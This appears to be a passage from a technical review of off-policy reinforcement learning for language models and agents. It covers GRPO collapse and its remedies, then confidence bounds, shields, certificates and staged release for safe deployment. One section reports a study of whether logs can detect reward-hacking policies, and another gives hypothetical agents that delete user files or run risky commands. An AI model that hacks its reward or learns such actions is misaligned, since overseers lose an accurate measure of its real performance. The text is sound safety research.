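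Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured when collapse occurs. They trained two Llama models on mathematics problems and varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes. In the main set of runs, training was stable when $S\eta$ was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$. The runs that collapsed did so after about

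$$t=\frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

updates, whatever the value of $S$. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth can therefore make a doomed run look healthy for ten times as long. With $S=32$, a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ led to collapse after 320 updates, while $8\times10^{-8}$ was still stable after about 1,400. The constant was twice as large for a Qwen model, so developers have to measure it again for each setup. Most settings had only one training seed.

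Some warning signs come earlier than others. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average response tripled in length within a few steps around update 110, long before the collapse near update 300. By their bound, tripling the length allows nine times as much error in the gradient. Gradient size and the gap between the two programs' probabilities also rose. Song and colleagues tracked how closely successive gradients aligned, but near the stability boundary this measure rose only shortly before the collapse. Longer responses don't always signal a coming collapse, since a model may also write more because it is learning to reason.

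### Which remedies work

Yu and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three seeds each and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. IcePop, one of the methods they tested, masks tokens whose ratio is too high or too low.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
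| Exact token ratios | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token-level TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Sequence-level MIS | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| Higher precision (FP16) | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS came first on every model, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. A badly chosen limit did far more damage than no correction. The first model scored 28.9% before any of this training. A fixed cap of 1.13 reduced its accuracy to 8.9%, and raising small weights to at least $(1+p)/2$ reduced it to 6.0%.

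**Higher precision.** *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes replacing BF16, the usual number format, with FP16, which rounds more finely. The switch gained less than 0.3 points on each model Yu and colleagues tested, and Zhang and colleagues' FP16 run collapsed much as their BF16 run had.

Many developers instead generate text in the coarser FP8 format because it is faster. Qiu and colleagues report speedups of 10–20% for an eight-billion-parameter model and 30–50% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both models learned about as well with TIS as they did with BF16, but the smaller model lost accuracy when TIS was not used.

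**Replay of expert routing.** The training program can reuse the generating program's choice of experts for each token. This removes what Yu and colleagues found to be a major source of extreme ratios, but requires storing every choice. They left replay out of their comparison, and Qiu and colleagues mention it only as an option for less stable cases. In a less demanding step, Qiu and colleagues kept the router, which picks the experts, in BF16 while the rest of the model ran in FP8. This lowered the mismatch, and raising the router's precision further made little difference. The samples are still old under either step, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that numerical consistency cannot correct for updates made since the model wrote the text.

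Zhang and colleagues wait for the surge in response length, then halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. The interval that worked best was about 1.8 times the number of updates before the surge. This schedule prevented collapse in Qwen models with four and eight billion parameters, and also stabilised the FP16 run and a run with MIS that would otherwise have failed. On the smaller model, an interval of 250 updates instead of 204 only postponed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 was derived from the same two models, so it may not suit others.

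Ye and colleagues add small random noise to every layer's input when the training program calculates its probabilities. The noise flattens the policy, so small numerical differences change the ratios less. On mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 37.9%, compared with 36.4% for token-level MIS and 35.8% for GRPO. With a seven-billion-parameter model that could also run Python code over several turns, the scores were 50.5%, 48.7% and 46.6%, in the same order. Token ratios worked best in the first setting and sequence ratios in the second, possibly because errors in the preceding text matter more over several turns.

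**Undoing bad updates.** After each update, Liang and colleagues copy the new weights to the generating program and have it solve validation problems. If it gives good answers too little probability compared with the training program, they restore the previous weights. Combined with TIS, this raised average accuracy with FP8 generation from 64.4% to 66.7% on a four-billion-parameter model and from 50.9% to 54.0% on a smaller one. The choice of which updates to undo mattered, since training still collapsed when they undid 67% of updates at random.

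### Objectives that expect off-policy data

A developer can also replace the training objective. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, present OAPL, which uses the recorded probabilities but no importance weights. It minimises

$$\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{q(y|x)}-\big(r-\hat V\big)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\ln\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r_i/\beta},$$

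where $r$ is the solution's reward, $G$ is the number of solutions to the problem, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model should stay to the policy that wrote them. If two of eight solutions are correct and $\beta=1$, the objective aims to make each correct solution 1.9 times as likely as before and each incorrect one 0.7 times as likely. The pull on a solution stops when it reaches its target, whereas GRPO's objective has no such target.

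On three mathematics competitions, OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance sampling, even though OAPL refreshed the program that generated its training data only every 50 updates and GRPO's data were at most one update old. OAPL also learned stably with refreshes every 100 updates. In a coding test where the delay reached about 400 updates, OAPL's model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a GRPO variant, after training on about 200,000 solutions instead of 650,000. But Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score when they tested it.

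Other new methods stay closer to standard training. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), from NVIDIA, uses one solution per problem and limits how far the policy can drift. Training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with data four updates old, and for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model with data eight updates old. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a new way of capping weights beat other GRPO variants on reasoning tasks.

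Reweighting tokens leaves an error in the credit each token receives. That credit depends on how the rest of the solution turned out, but the old policy generated the rest. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the credit and the token's weight. In a search task, it remained stable while most of the other methods tested collapsed late in training.

### Rounding, step size or the loss

Researchers disagree about why these runs fail. The best evidence that numerical precision is a cause comes from Qiu and colleagues' test without TIS. Changing only the generating program's number format reduced accuracy, so rounding can do harm by itself. The FP16 run that collapsed shows that finer rounding does not always prevent failure.

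Zhang and colleagues blame the optimisation process. When they cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch between the two programs stayed small, which suggests that it isn't just constant background noise. They hypothesise that large, noisy updates push the model into regions where tiny numerical differences have large effects. When Liang and colleagues tested learning-rate decay with FP8 generation, training remained unstable on both of their models, so smaller steps may not be enough when the mismatch is severe.

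Ritter and colleagues blame the loss, arguing that GRPO assumes on-policy data and that importance weights add variance. OAPL's tolerance of old samples supports this, but OAPL also differs from GRPO in how strongly it constrains the model and how often it refreshes the weights. Pan's corrected results weaken the case, because an ordinary loss with TIS still worked when the weights were refreshed every 96 updates, though on easier problems and for only 100 updates.

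The explanations are compatible. Rounding creates an initial error, long responses and large updates can magnify it, and the loss affects how much error training can tolerate. None of these experiments varied all the factors on the same model, so the factors' relative importance remains unclear.

### What applies to a separate explorer

A separate explorer makes the scale problem much worse. If a student gives each token of an explorer's 1,000-token solution 90% of the explorer's probability, the sequence ratio is about $10^{-46}$. Capping large ratios doesn't help when the ratio is this small. Token ratios are less extreme, but a token that has 50% probability under the explorer and 1% under the student gets a weight of 0.02, and IcePop would probably discard it. The explorer's most useful discoveries are often things the student would rarely write, so accurate reweighting removes much of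 their influence. Exploration-Distillation avoids this by ignoring the ratios.

Finer rounding and expert replay cannot close a gap that the designer created on purpose. Song and colleagues' stability rule assumes that the gap returns to zero at each refresh, which never happens with a separate explorer. CIS relies on Yu and colleagues' finding that the size of the disagreement hardly depends on the model's confidence, but they measured this for numerical noise, and it may not hold for an explorer trained to make different choices. Ye and colleagues' noise has to be large enough to cover the mismatch without distorting the policy, which is probably impossible when the mismatch is large.

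OAPL comes closest to this situation, but its old samples still came from earlier versions of the same model. With a separate explorer, its objective would pull the student towards the explorer's behaviour. If every solution to a problem earns the same reward, the target for each probability ratio is 1, so the student fits the objective best by copying the explorer, whereas under GRPO it would learn nothing from the same group. If the explorer deletes a user's files in 5% of its successful solutions, OAPL would therefore train the student to do so equally often, unless the reward penalised it.

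The credit problem that *COPC* addresses also becomes more dangerous. Suppose an exploring agent runs a risky command on a server and then skilfully repairs the damage. It earns full reward, so the command gets credit. A student that learns to run the command but not to repair the damage will break the server, even if every token has the correct weight.

Pan's advice to log the generating policy's own probabilities still applies with a separate explorer, and so does testing the student in the software that will serve it.

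These studies measure success by stability and by accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, coding and search. Yu and colleagues also tested general knowledge, but none of the studies reports refusals, honesty or harmful actions among its main results. A stable run can still teach unsafe behaviour. For example, an update that taught the model to cheat would pass Liang and colleagues' check if the cheating worked equally well in both programs.

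## Testing the transferred policy before deployment

After training, a developer has a candidate policy and usually a baseline, which is whatever does the job now: an older model, a simple controller or a human procedure. The release decision depends on whether the evidence justifies replacing the baseline. It can follow five steps:

1. Before training, set aside some episodes and use them for nothing else.
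2. Train on the remaining data and choose one candidate.
3. Estimate the candidate's reward and its cost separately, either from the held-out episodes or by running it where accidents do no harm.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the reward and an upper confidence bound on the cost.
5. Release the candidate if the reward bound is at least as high as the baseline's reward and the cost bound is within the limit $d$. Otherwise, keep the baseline.

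Reward and cost need separate estimates because, as in training, a high reward could offset crashes in a combined score. The candidate has to pass both tests, so running each at 95% confidence is enough. A policy that breaks the cost limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the cost test, and therefore of being accepted, whatever its reward.

### High-confidence policy improvement

In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed a version of this procedure for cases where the candidate cannot run before release. They called it high-confidence policy improvement. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, explain the calculation. Each logged episode has a return $G_i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and an importance weight $w_i$. A t-test on the products $X_i=w_iG_i$ gives the lower bound

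$$\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the products, $n$ is the number of episodes and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level.

Suppose 1,000 held-out episodes give the candidate policy a weighted average return of 0.70, and the baseline's return is 0.65. If the weighted returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% lower bound is 0.67 and the candidate passes. If the standard deviation is 2, which can happen when the explorer behaved quite differently from the candidate, the bound is 0.60, so the baseline stays even though the candidate's estimated return is higher.

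The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which may be false when a few episodes have enormous weights. Thomas and colleagues therefore describe a policy that passes the test as only "semi-safe". If the log happens to lack those episodes, the estimate is usually too low. As with clipping, this error is conservative for reward but dangerous for cost, because it makes the policy look safer than it is.

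The developer can avoid this by scoring safety as a reward, $1-C/C_{\max}$, and calculating a lower bound on that reward. Here $C$ is an episode's cost and $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost. In the earlier example with three actions, the explorer never tried action C, and the weighted estimate of cost was 0.9 when the true cost was 1.9. Using the safety score on the same log gives an estimated cost of 1.9. Any action missing from the log now counts as if it had the maximum cost, which was 100 in that example, and clipping the ratios also biases the estimated cost upwards. The bound is usually looser, though, because harmless episodes now contribute their noisy weights too.

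Candidates that resemble the policy that produced the log are also more likely to pass, because their importance weights vary less. To counter this, Cohen, Yu and Wright deploy several different safe policies and split data collection equally among them, so that a wider range of candidates has a chance to pass. If the log comes from an unrestrained explorer, the candidates with the tightest bounds will be those that behave most like the explorer.

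### Why the data that chose a policy cannot certify it

Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates that all break the cost limit. If each has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. More generally, *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how picking the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe favours estimates that understate the risk.

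Testing many candidate policies raises the chance of approving an unsafe one. The simplest way to avoid this is to choose one candidate with the training data and test it once on the held-out data. A developer who wants to test 20 candidates and keep the total chance of error at 5% can test each at 99.75% confidence, which requires more data. Adjusting a failed candidate and retesting it on the same episodes raises the chance of error again, because the developer is then using the test data to choose. A new version needs new test data or a stricter threshold.

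### Changing the baseline only where there is enough data

The test above accepts or rejects a whole policy. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published in 2019, works action by action. It counts how often each action was logged in each state. If the count is at or below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those above the threshold.

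The table shows an example with a threshold of 20 records.

| Action | Baseline | Records | Estimated value | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 50% | 400 | 6 | 0% |
| Steer left | 30% | 150 | 8 | 80% |
| Steer right | 20% | 4 | 11 | 20% |

An ordinary algorithm would always steer right, based on an estimate from four records. SPIBB ignores that estimate and keeps steering right 20% of the time, because the log has too few records to justify a change. The drawback is that it does this even if steering right is dangerous.

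As Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) explain in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, SPIBB guarantees only that, with high probability, the new policy earns at most $\zeta$ less than the baseline, where $\zeta$ depends on the threshold. The guarantee concerns reward, so the method relies on a baseline that is already safe. Data from a separate explorer could help by raising the counts for actions the baseline rarely takes.

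A policy can also abstain, leaving the decision to an expert or a default rule. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin et al., 2026) studies this for a single choice between two options, such as whether to treat a patient. The algorithm uses half the data to find the best policy and others that do almost as well. It turns each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one, then uses the other half of the data to choose among the abstaining policies.

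They prove that, with high probability, the shortfall relative to the best policy in the class is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2}.$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class (it is not the cost limit) and $\kappa$ is the smallest probability of either option appearing in the log. The bonus $p$ is how much better the default does than a coin toss between the options. Quadrupling the data cuts this bound to roughly a quarter, but only halves the usual bound without abstention. The proof assumes no hidden confounding. It also covers only single decisions, so it does not extend directly to a robot whose choices affect its later states.

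### Actions that nobody has tried

Recommendation systems regularly face this gap in coverage, because new songs and films keep arriving. Safe OPG (Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient), a method by Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, trains a policy under the condition that a lower bound on its reward stays above a threshold:

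$$\hat V_-=\bar z-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\operatorname{Var}(z)}{n-1}}-\frac{7\,\tau\, r_{\max}\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},\qquad z_i=r_i\min\Big(\tau,\frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)}\Big).$$

Here $x_i$ describes the user, $r_i$ is the reward, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\tau$ caps the importance ratio. Unlike the t-test, this bound does not assume a normal distribution, but large ratios make it much looser. With 1,000 records, rewards of at most 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone lowers the bound by 0.086 when the cap is 10 and by 0.86 when it is 100.

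Safe OPG trains the policy on one half of the log and calculates the bound on the other, the test half. If the bound falls below the threshold, a penalty pushes the policy toward the recorded choices that led to good outcomes. As Kiyohara and colleagues point out, the bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the test half. But their algorithm uses the test half to adjust the penalty at every step, which weakens that independence. A third, untouched set of records would give a cleaner final test.

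Safe OPG was tested on simulated users built from a million film ratings. The policy that produced the log chose among 800 films and never recommended 200 others. Safe OPG almost always met the threshold of 95% of that policy's reward, while existing methods sometimes fell far below it.

However, Safe OPG hardly ever recommended the new films. A film missing from the log adds nothing to $\bar z$, so the bound counts its reward as zero. If a policy otherwise matches the old one but gives new films 5% of its recommendations, its estimated reward falls to the threshold even before anything is subtracted for uncertainty.

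### Limiting how far the new policy can move

Conformal policy control, the method in Prinster and colleagues' paper, finds a mixture of a safe policy and an optimised one. It limits the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the safe policy's. The result is close to the safe policy when the limit is very low and close to the optimised policy when it is very high.

To set the limit, the method reweights data from the safe policy to estimate the risk of each mixture. It starts at the safe end and tests more aggressive mixtures in turn, stopping at the first whose estimated risk, after a correction for limited data, exceeds the tolerance. This avoids choosing a more aggressive mixture whose estimated risk is low only by chance. During deployment, the system draws actions from the policies and rejects some of them so that the accepted ones follow the chosen mixture. A user can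 change the tolerance without retraining either policy.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on problems that included designing biological molecules, where a violation was a design that could not be made. Moderate risk limits sometimes improved the search, because the agent wasted fewer trials on impossible designs. The guarantee requires bounded losses and an environment that does not change. It limits only the expected loss, averaged over possible calibration data sets, so an unlucky data set can still produce a policy that exceeds the tolerance.

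### Ruling out dangerous actions

Some methods calculate which actions could lead to harm. Galesloot and colleagues extend SPIBB with a shield, a rule that forbids actions with too high a risk. From the log, they estimate the probability of each transition and add a margin of error,

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the log contains that action in that state and $\delta_T$ is the permitted error for one transition. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within these margins. It allows an action only if the agent could still reach its target without passing through an unsafe state, with at least a chosen probability.

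The margins shrink slowly. With 50 possible transitions and 95% confidence overall, $\delta_T$ is 0.001. After 100 harmless tries of an action, the shield must still allow for about a 20% probability of harm. After 10,000 tries, this falls to about 2%.

Across four benchmarks, adding the shield to SPIBB prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. The method assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. It also ignores risks the agent has already taken. If the required probability of staying safe is 95%, an agent could take a 5% risk, survive, and then take another. Its chance of surviving ten such risks would be only about 60%.

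*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents MoViL, a method that checks actions while the deployed agent is running. MoViL starts with all states that are safe now, then repeatedly removes those from which no action leads to a remaining state. This gradually eliminates infeasible states, such as one where a car is too close to a wall to stop. MoViL uses classifiers trained on recorded transitions, so it doesn't need a model of the environment.

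During use, MoViL scores each action the policy proposes with two classifier networks. If the lower score falls below a threshold, a fallback picks another action according to estimated cost. MoViL met the average cost limit on all 17 simulated driving and robot tasks, and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. Its main theorem assumes that the same action always has the same result and that the classifiers' errors stay within known bounds, so a passing score does not prove that an action is safe.

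### Certifying the data or the policy

A certificate can apply to the training data or to the trained policy. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) calculated both on 15 simulated tasks in which robots had to run, reach goals or press buttons within a cost limit.

Their method first learns from pairs of short clips, each pair labelled to show which clip is safer. It uses the result to score every recorded episode, keeps the highest-scoring ones and trains a policy to imitate them. To certify this selection, they draw 200 episodes at random from the whole data set and label each as within or over the cost limit.

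The test starts with the top 15% of episodes, which contains about 30 of the 200 labelled ones, and checks whether at most 25% of that selection is unsafe. If the true share were just above 25%, seven or eight of the 30 would be unsafe on average, and the chance of finding four or fewer would be below 10%. The method therefore certifies the selection at 90% confidence if four or fewer of the 30 are unsafe. It then tests larger selections until one fails. If the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

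To certify the trained policies, Haroon and Fleming ran each one for 2,000 new episodes and calculated an upper bound on its expected cost, again at 90% confidence.

| | Certificate for the data | Certificate for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity it limits | Share of unsafe episodes in the training data | Expected cost of the policy |
| Evidence | 200 labelled recordings | 2,000 new episodes per trained policy |
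| When it is available | Before training | After the policy has run |
| Tasks certified | 4 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The policies' average cost was within the limit on 12 tasks, but two of these had no policy certificate. On one, the average was 18.4 and the limit was 25, but the upper bound for the worst training run was 26.1. On the other, PointCircle1, the average was about 21. Three of its five training runs produced policies with average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two produced policies with average costs of 27.6 and 59.1.

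The bad runs were hard to predict from the data. Haroon and Fleming compared the cost of 75 trained policies with the size of the selection, the share of the data it kept and the share of the selection that was unsafe. After they adjusted for differences between tasks, the correlations were between 0.30 and 0.36, so each measure accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in cost.

Clean data can also produce an unsafe policy. On a swimming task, 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well below the 25% target, although the 200 labels were too few to certify that the target was met. The resulting policy had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. Even policies trained only on episodes within the cost limit exceeded it on average on three of the 15 tasks. Imitation errors can lead a policy into situations that none of the safe recordings cover.

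A certificate for the data is still useful because it requires no interaction with the environment and several algorithms can train on the same data. Haroon and Fleming retrained CDT, an established offline method, on certified data from the four tasks. All 36 runs stayed within the limit, whereas CDT had exceeded it on two of the four tasks when trained on the full data.

The guarantee limits the probability that the method issues a wrong certificate, but a large share of issued certificates can still be wrong when certificates are rare. In 6,000 simulated draws of labels for a four-legged running robot, the method issued 25 certificates, and all of them were wrong. A developer can estimate the largest share that may be wrong by dividing the permitted error by the estimated certification rate. With a permitted error of 10% and a certification rate of 65%, up to about 15% of certificates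 may be wrong.

A policy that meets a cost limit on average can still exceed it in many episodes. The 90% upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit was 22.4% across all tasks for the policies trained on selected data, and 62.7% for policies that imitated the whole data set. A developer who cares about individual episodes should test how often the policy exceeds the limit as well as the policy's average cost.

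### How many episodes a rare violation needs

If a policy violates the safety rule in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs enough episodes that a policy at exactly that rate would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$0.999^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}994.2 .$$

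That means 2,995 episodes with no violations. The requirement rises to about 4,740 episodes if there is one violation and about 6,300 if there are two. The developer must fix the number of episodes in advance, because extending a failed test until it passes is another way of selecting a lucky result.

Policies that meet the limit often fail this test. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a violation, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 74% chance. A developer who expects a policy to be only slightly better than the limit needs a much longer test that tolerates a few violations.

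For a limit of one in 10,000, the number of clean episodes needed rises to 29,956, and for one in a million, to about three million. Running that many episodes may be feasible in a simulator, but it usually isn't in a road test or a hospital trial. The right limit also depends on how many episodes the service runs. With a limit of 0.1%, a service that runs a million episodes a day could have up to 1,000 violations a day.

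The calculation applies only to independent episodes. Repeating 50 traffic scenarios 60 times gives 3,000 runs, but if the policy handles a scenario the same way each time, those runs provide little more information than the first 50. The test also needs a reliable way to detect violations. If the detector misses half of them, 2,995 apparently clean episodes only show that the true violation rate is below about 0.2%.

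### When the bound stops applying

A confidence bound applies only to the tested policy under the tested conditions. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a safety rule on 1% of wet trips and never on dry ones. If 5% of the test trips are wet, its overall violation rate is 0.05%, which is within a limit of 0.1%. In a season when 40% of trips are wet, the same policy has a violation rate of 0.4%. Testing wet and dry trips separately would have exposed the problem, but only if the developer had anticipated that rain might matter.

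People can cause such changes too. Other drivers may learn that a cautious car always gives way, and users of a language model may search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. A bound estimated from ordinary prompts does not cover prompts chosen to cause failures.

Any further learning also ends the guarantee, because the updated policy is not the one the developer tested. The PointCircle1 results show how much two policies from the same algorithm can differ. If the agent learns continuously, the developer can freeze a version for release and train a copy in the background, but each new version needs its own test. The guarantee also ends if the developer changes how the policy picks actions, for example by raising the sampling temperature, changing the system prompt or using coarser number formats.

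### Whether logs can reveal reward hacking

A candidate policy can pass a reward test by exploiting a flaw in the reward. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (Roussel, 2026) examined whether off-policy evaluation would flag such a candidate before it ran. In Wordle, a player has up to six guesses to find a hidden word, and the game marks which guessed letters are in the right place and which are in the word but in the wrong place. The flawed reward gave too much credit for correct letters in the wrong place. The true score was higher the sooner the player found the word.

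Roussel first tried to train a small language model to exploit its reward through ordinary reinforcement learning. Seven attempts failed, even though Roussel made stalling more rewarding and, in the last attempt, removed the penalty for moving away from the original model. In the sixth, games grew to six turns partway through training, but the behaviour had disappeared by the end. Roussel then wrote a program that exploited the reward, and trained the model to imitate that program.

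One policy was initially classed as a hacker because its true score appeared to fall by 0.051. When Roussel repeated the training and compared policies on the same hidden words, the changes were −0.002 and +0.002. Roussel withdrew the result and attributed it to the winner's curse, in which selecting results with a noisy test favors exaggerated estimates.

The log contains 2,000 games played by an honest policy that made 15% of its guesses at random. For each policy, the table gives the effective sample size as a share of those games, and the share of the policy's guesses that the honest policy would make almost only when guessing at random.

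| Policy | Effective sample size | Guesses the honest policy would hardly make |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 64% | 5% |
| Genuine improvement | 3% | 1% |
| Worse player | 12% | 12% |
| Three hackers | 0% | 15–16% |

With a cut-off of 5%, the test flagged all three hacking policies, but it also flagged the genuine improvement. The worse player passed, and its estimated reward of 0.365 was close to the true 0.355, so the log contained enough data to reject it. A low effective sample size therefore meant that a policy had moved too far from the log for a reliable estimate, whether or not it was hacking.

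Roussel also compared a reward-hacking policy with a harmless policy whose importance weights varied about as much. Of six measures of the weights and estimates that might distinguish the two, four tended in the expected direction. But none tracked the gap between the flawed reward and the true score clearly enough to meet the criterion Roussel had set in advance.

The share of unusual guesses separated the groups, but Roussel did not test a hacker that makes only plausible guesses or a harmless policy with unusual taste. All the hackers imitated programs built around the same flawed reward. A hacker that emerged gradually during training might stay closer to the honest policy and be harder to flag. The study used one small model and one random seed for the evaluations.

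Before release, the developer needs a measure of the real goal that is separate from the reward and detailed enough to register the damage from reward hacking. One reward-hacking model earned a higher flawed reward than the model it started from (0.527, up from 0.390) and solved more games (64.5%, up from 53.0%), but its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer. A release test based on the reward or on the share of games solved would have approved it, even with a more accurate estimate of the reward. When the log cannot support an estimate of the real goal, the developer has to test the candidate directly.

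### Releasing in stages

Even a candidate that passes every test should not replace the baseline everywhere at once. It can first run alongside the baseline, proposing actions without carrying them out, which reveals strange proposals but not their consequences. The candidate can then handle a small number of real episodes under supervision. After 299 episodes without a violation, the developer can rule out a violation rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, and after 2,995, a rate of 0.1% or more. These figures apply to the candidate alone only if the supervisor's interventions count as violations. Otherwise they describe the candidate and supervisor together.

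Kiyohara and colleagues' second method, DEPSUE, is designed to be less conservative than Safe OPG. It releases a series of policies and gradually relaxes the safety penalty, using the margin by which earlier releases beat the threshold. In further experiments, including some with real data, it recommended new items without breaking the reward requirement. This works for a recommendation system because good earlier results can make up for a few poor suggestions. The same rule would be wrong for irreversible harm, because a series of safe journeys does not make a later fatal crash acceptable.

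Monitoring has to continue after full release. Suppose the permitted rate is 0.1% and the developer reviews violations in batches of 10,000 episodes. A policy at the limit averages ten violations per batch. An alarm that goes off at 20 violations would give a false alarm in about 0.3% of batches and would catch a threefold increase in the violation rate about 98% of the time. Over 100 batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 30%. If even one violation would be serious, the alarm should instead be triggered by near misses, such as short following distances or actions that a filter had to block.

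Continuing to run the baseline policy on a small random share of episodes helps the developer find the cause of an alarm. If violations rise under both policies, conditions have probably changed, and going back to the baseline may not be enough. If they rise only under the new policy, the developer should withdraw it. The developer should decide what will trigger a withdrawal before release, when there is less pressure to explain away bad results.

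The baseline must also be able to take over. A developer who has retrained it, deleted its software or dismissed its human operators no longer has a tested fallback. Taking over in the middle of an episode is harder, because the baseline, like SaGui's guide, has to continue from whatever state the other policy has reached. Tests of the switch should therefore start from states that the new policy reaches, including the worst ones.
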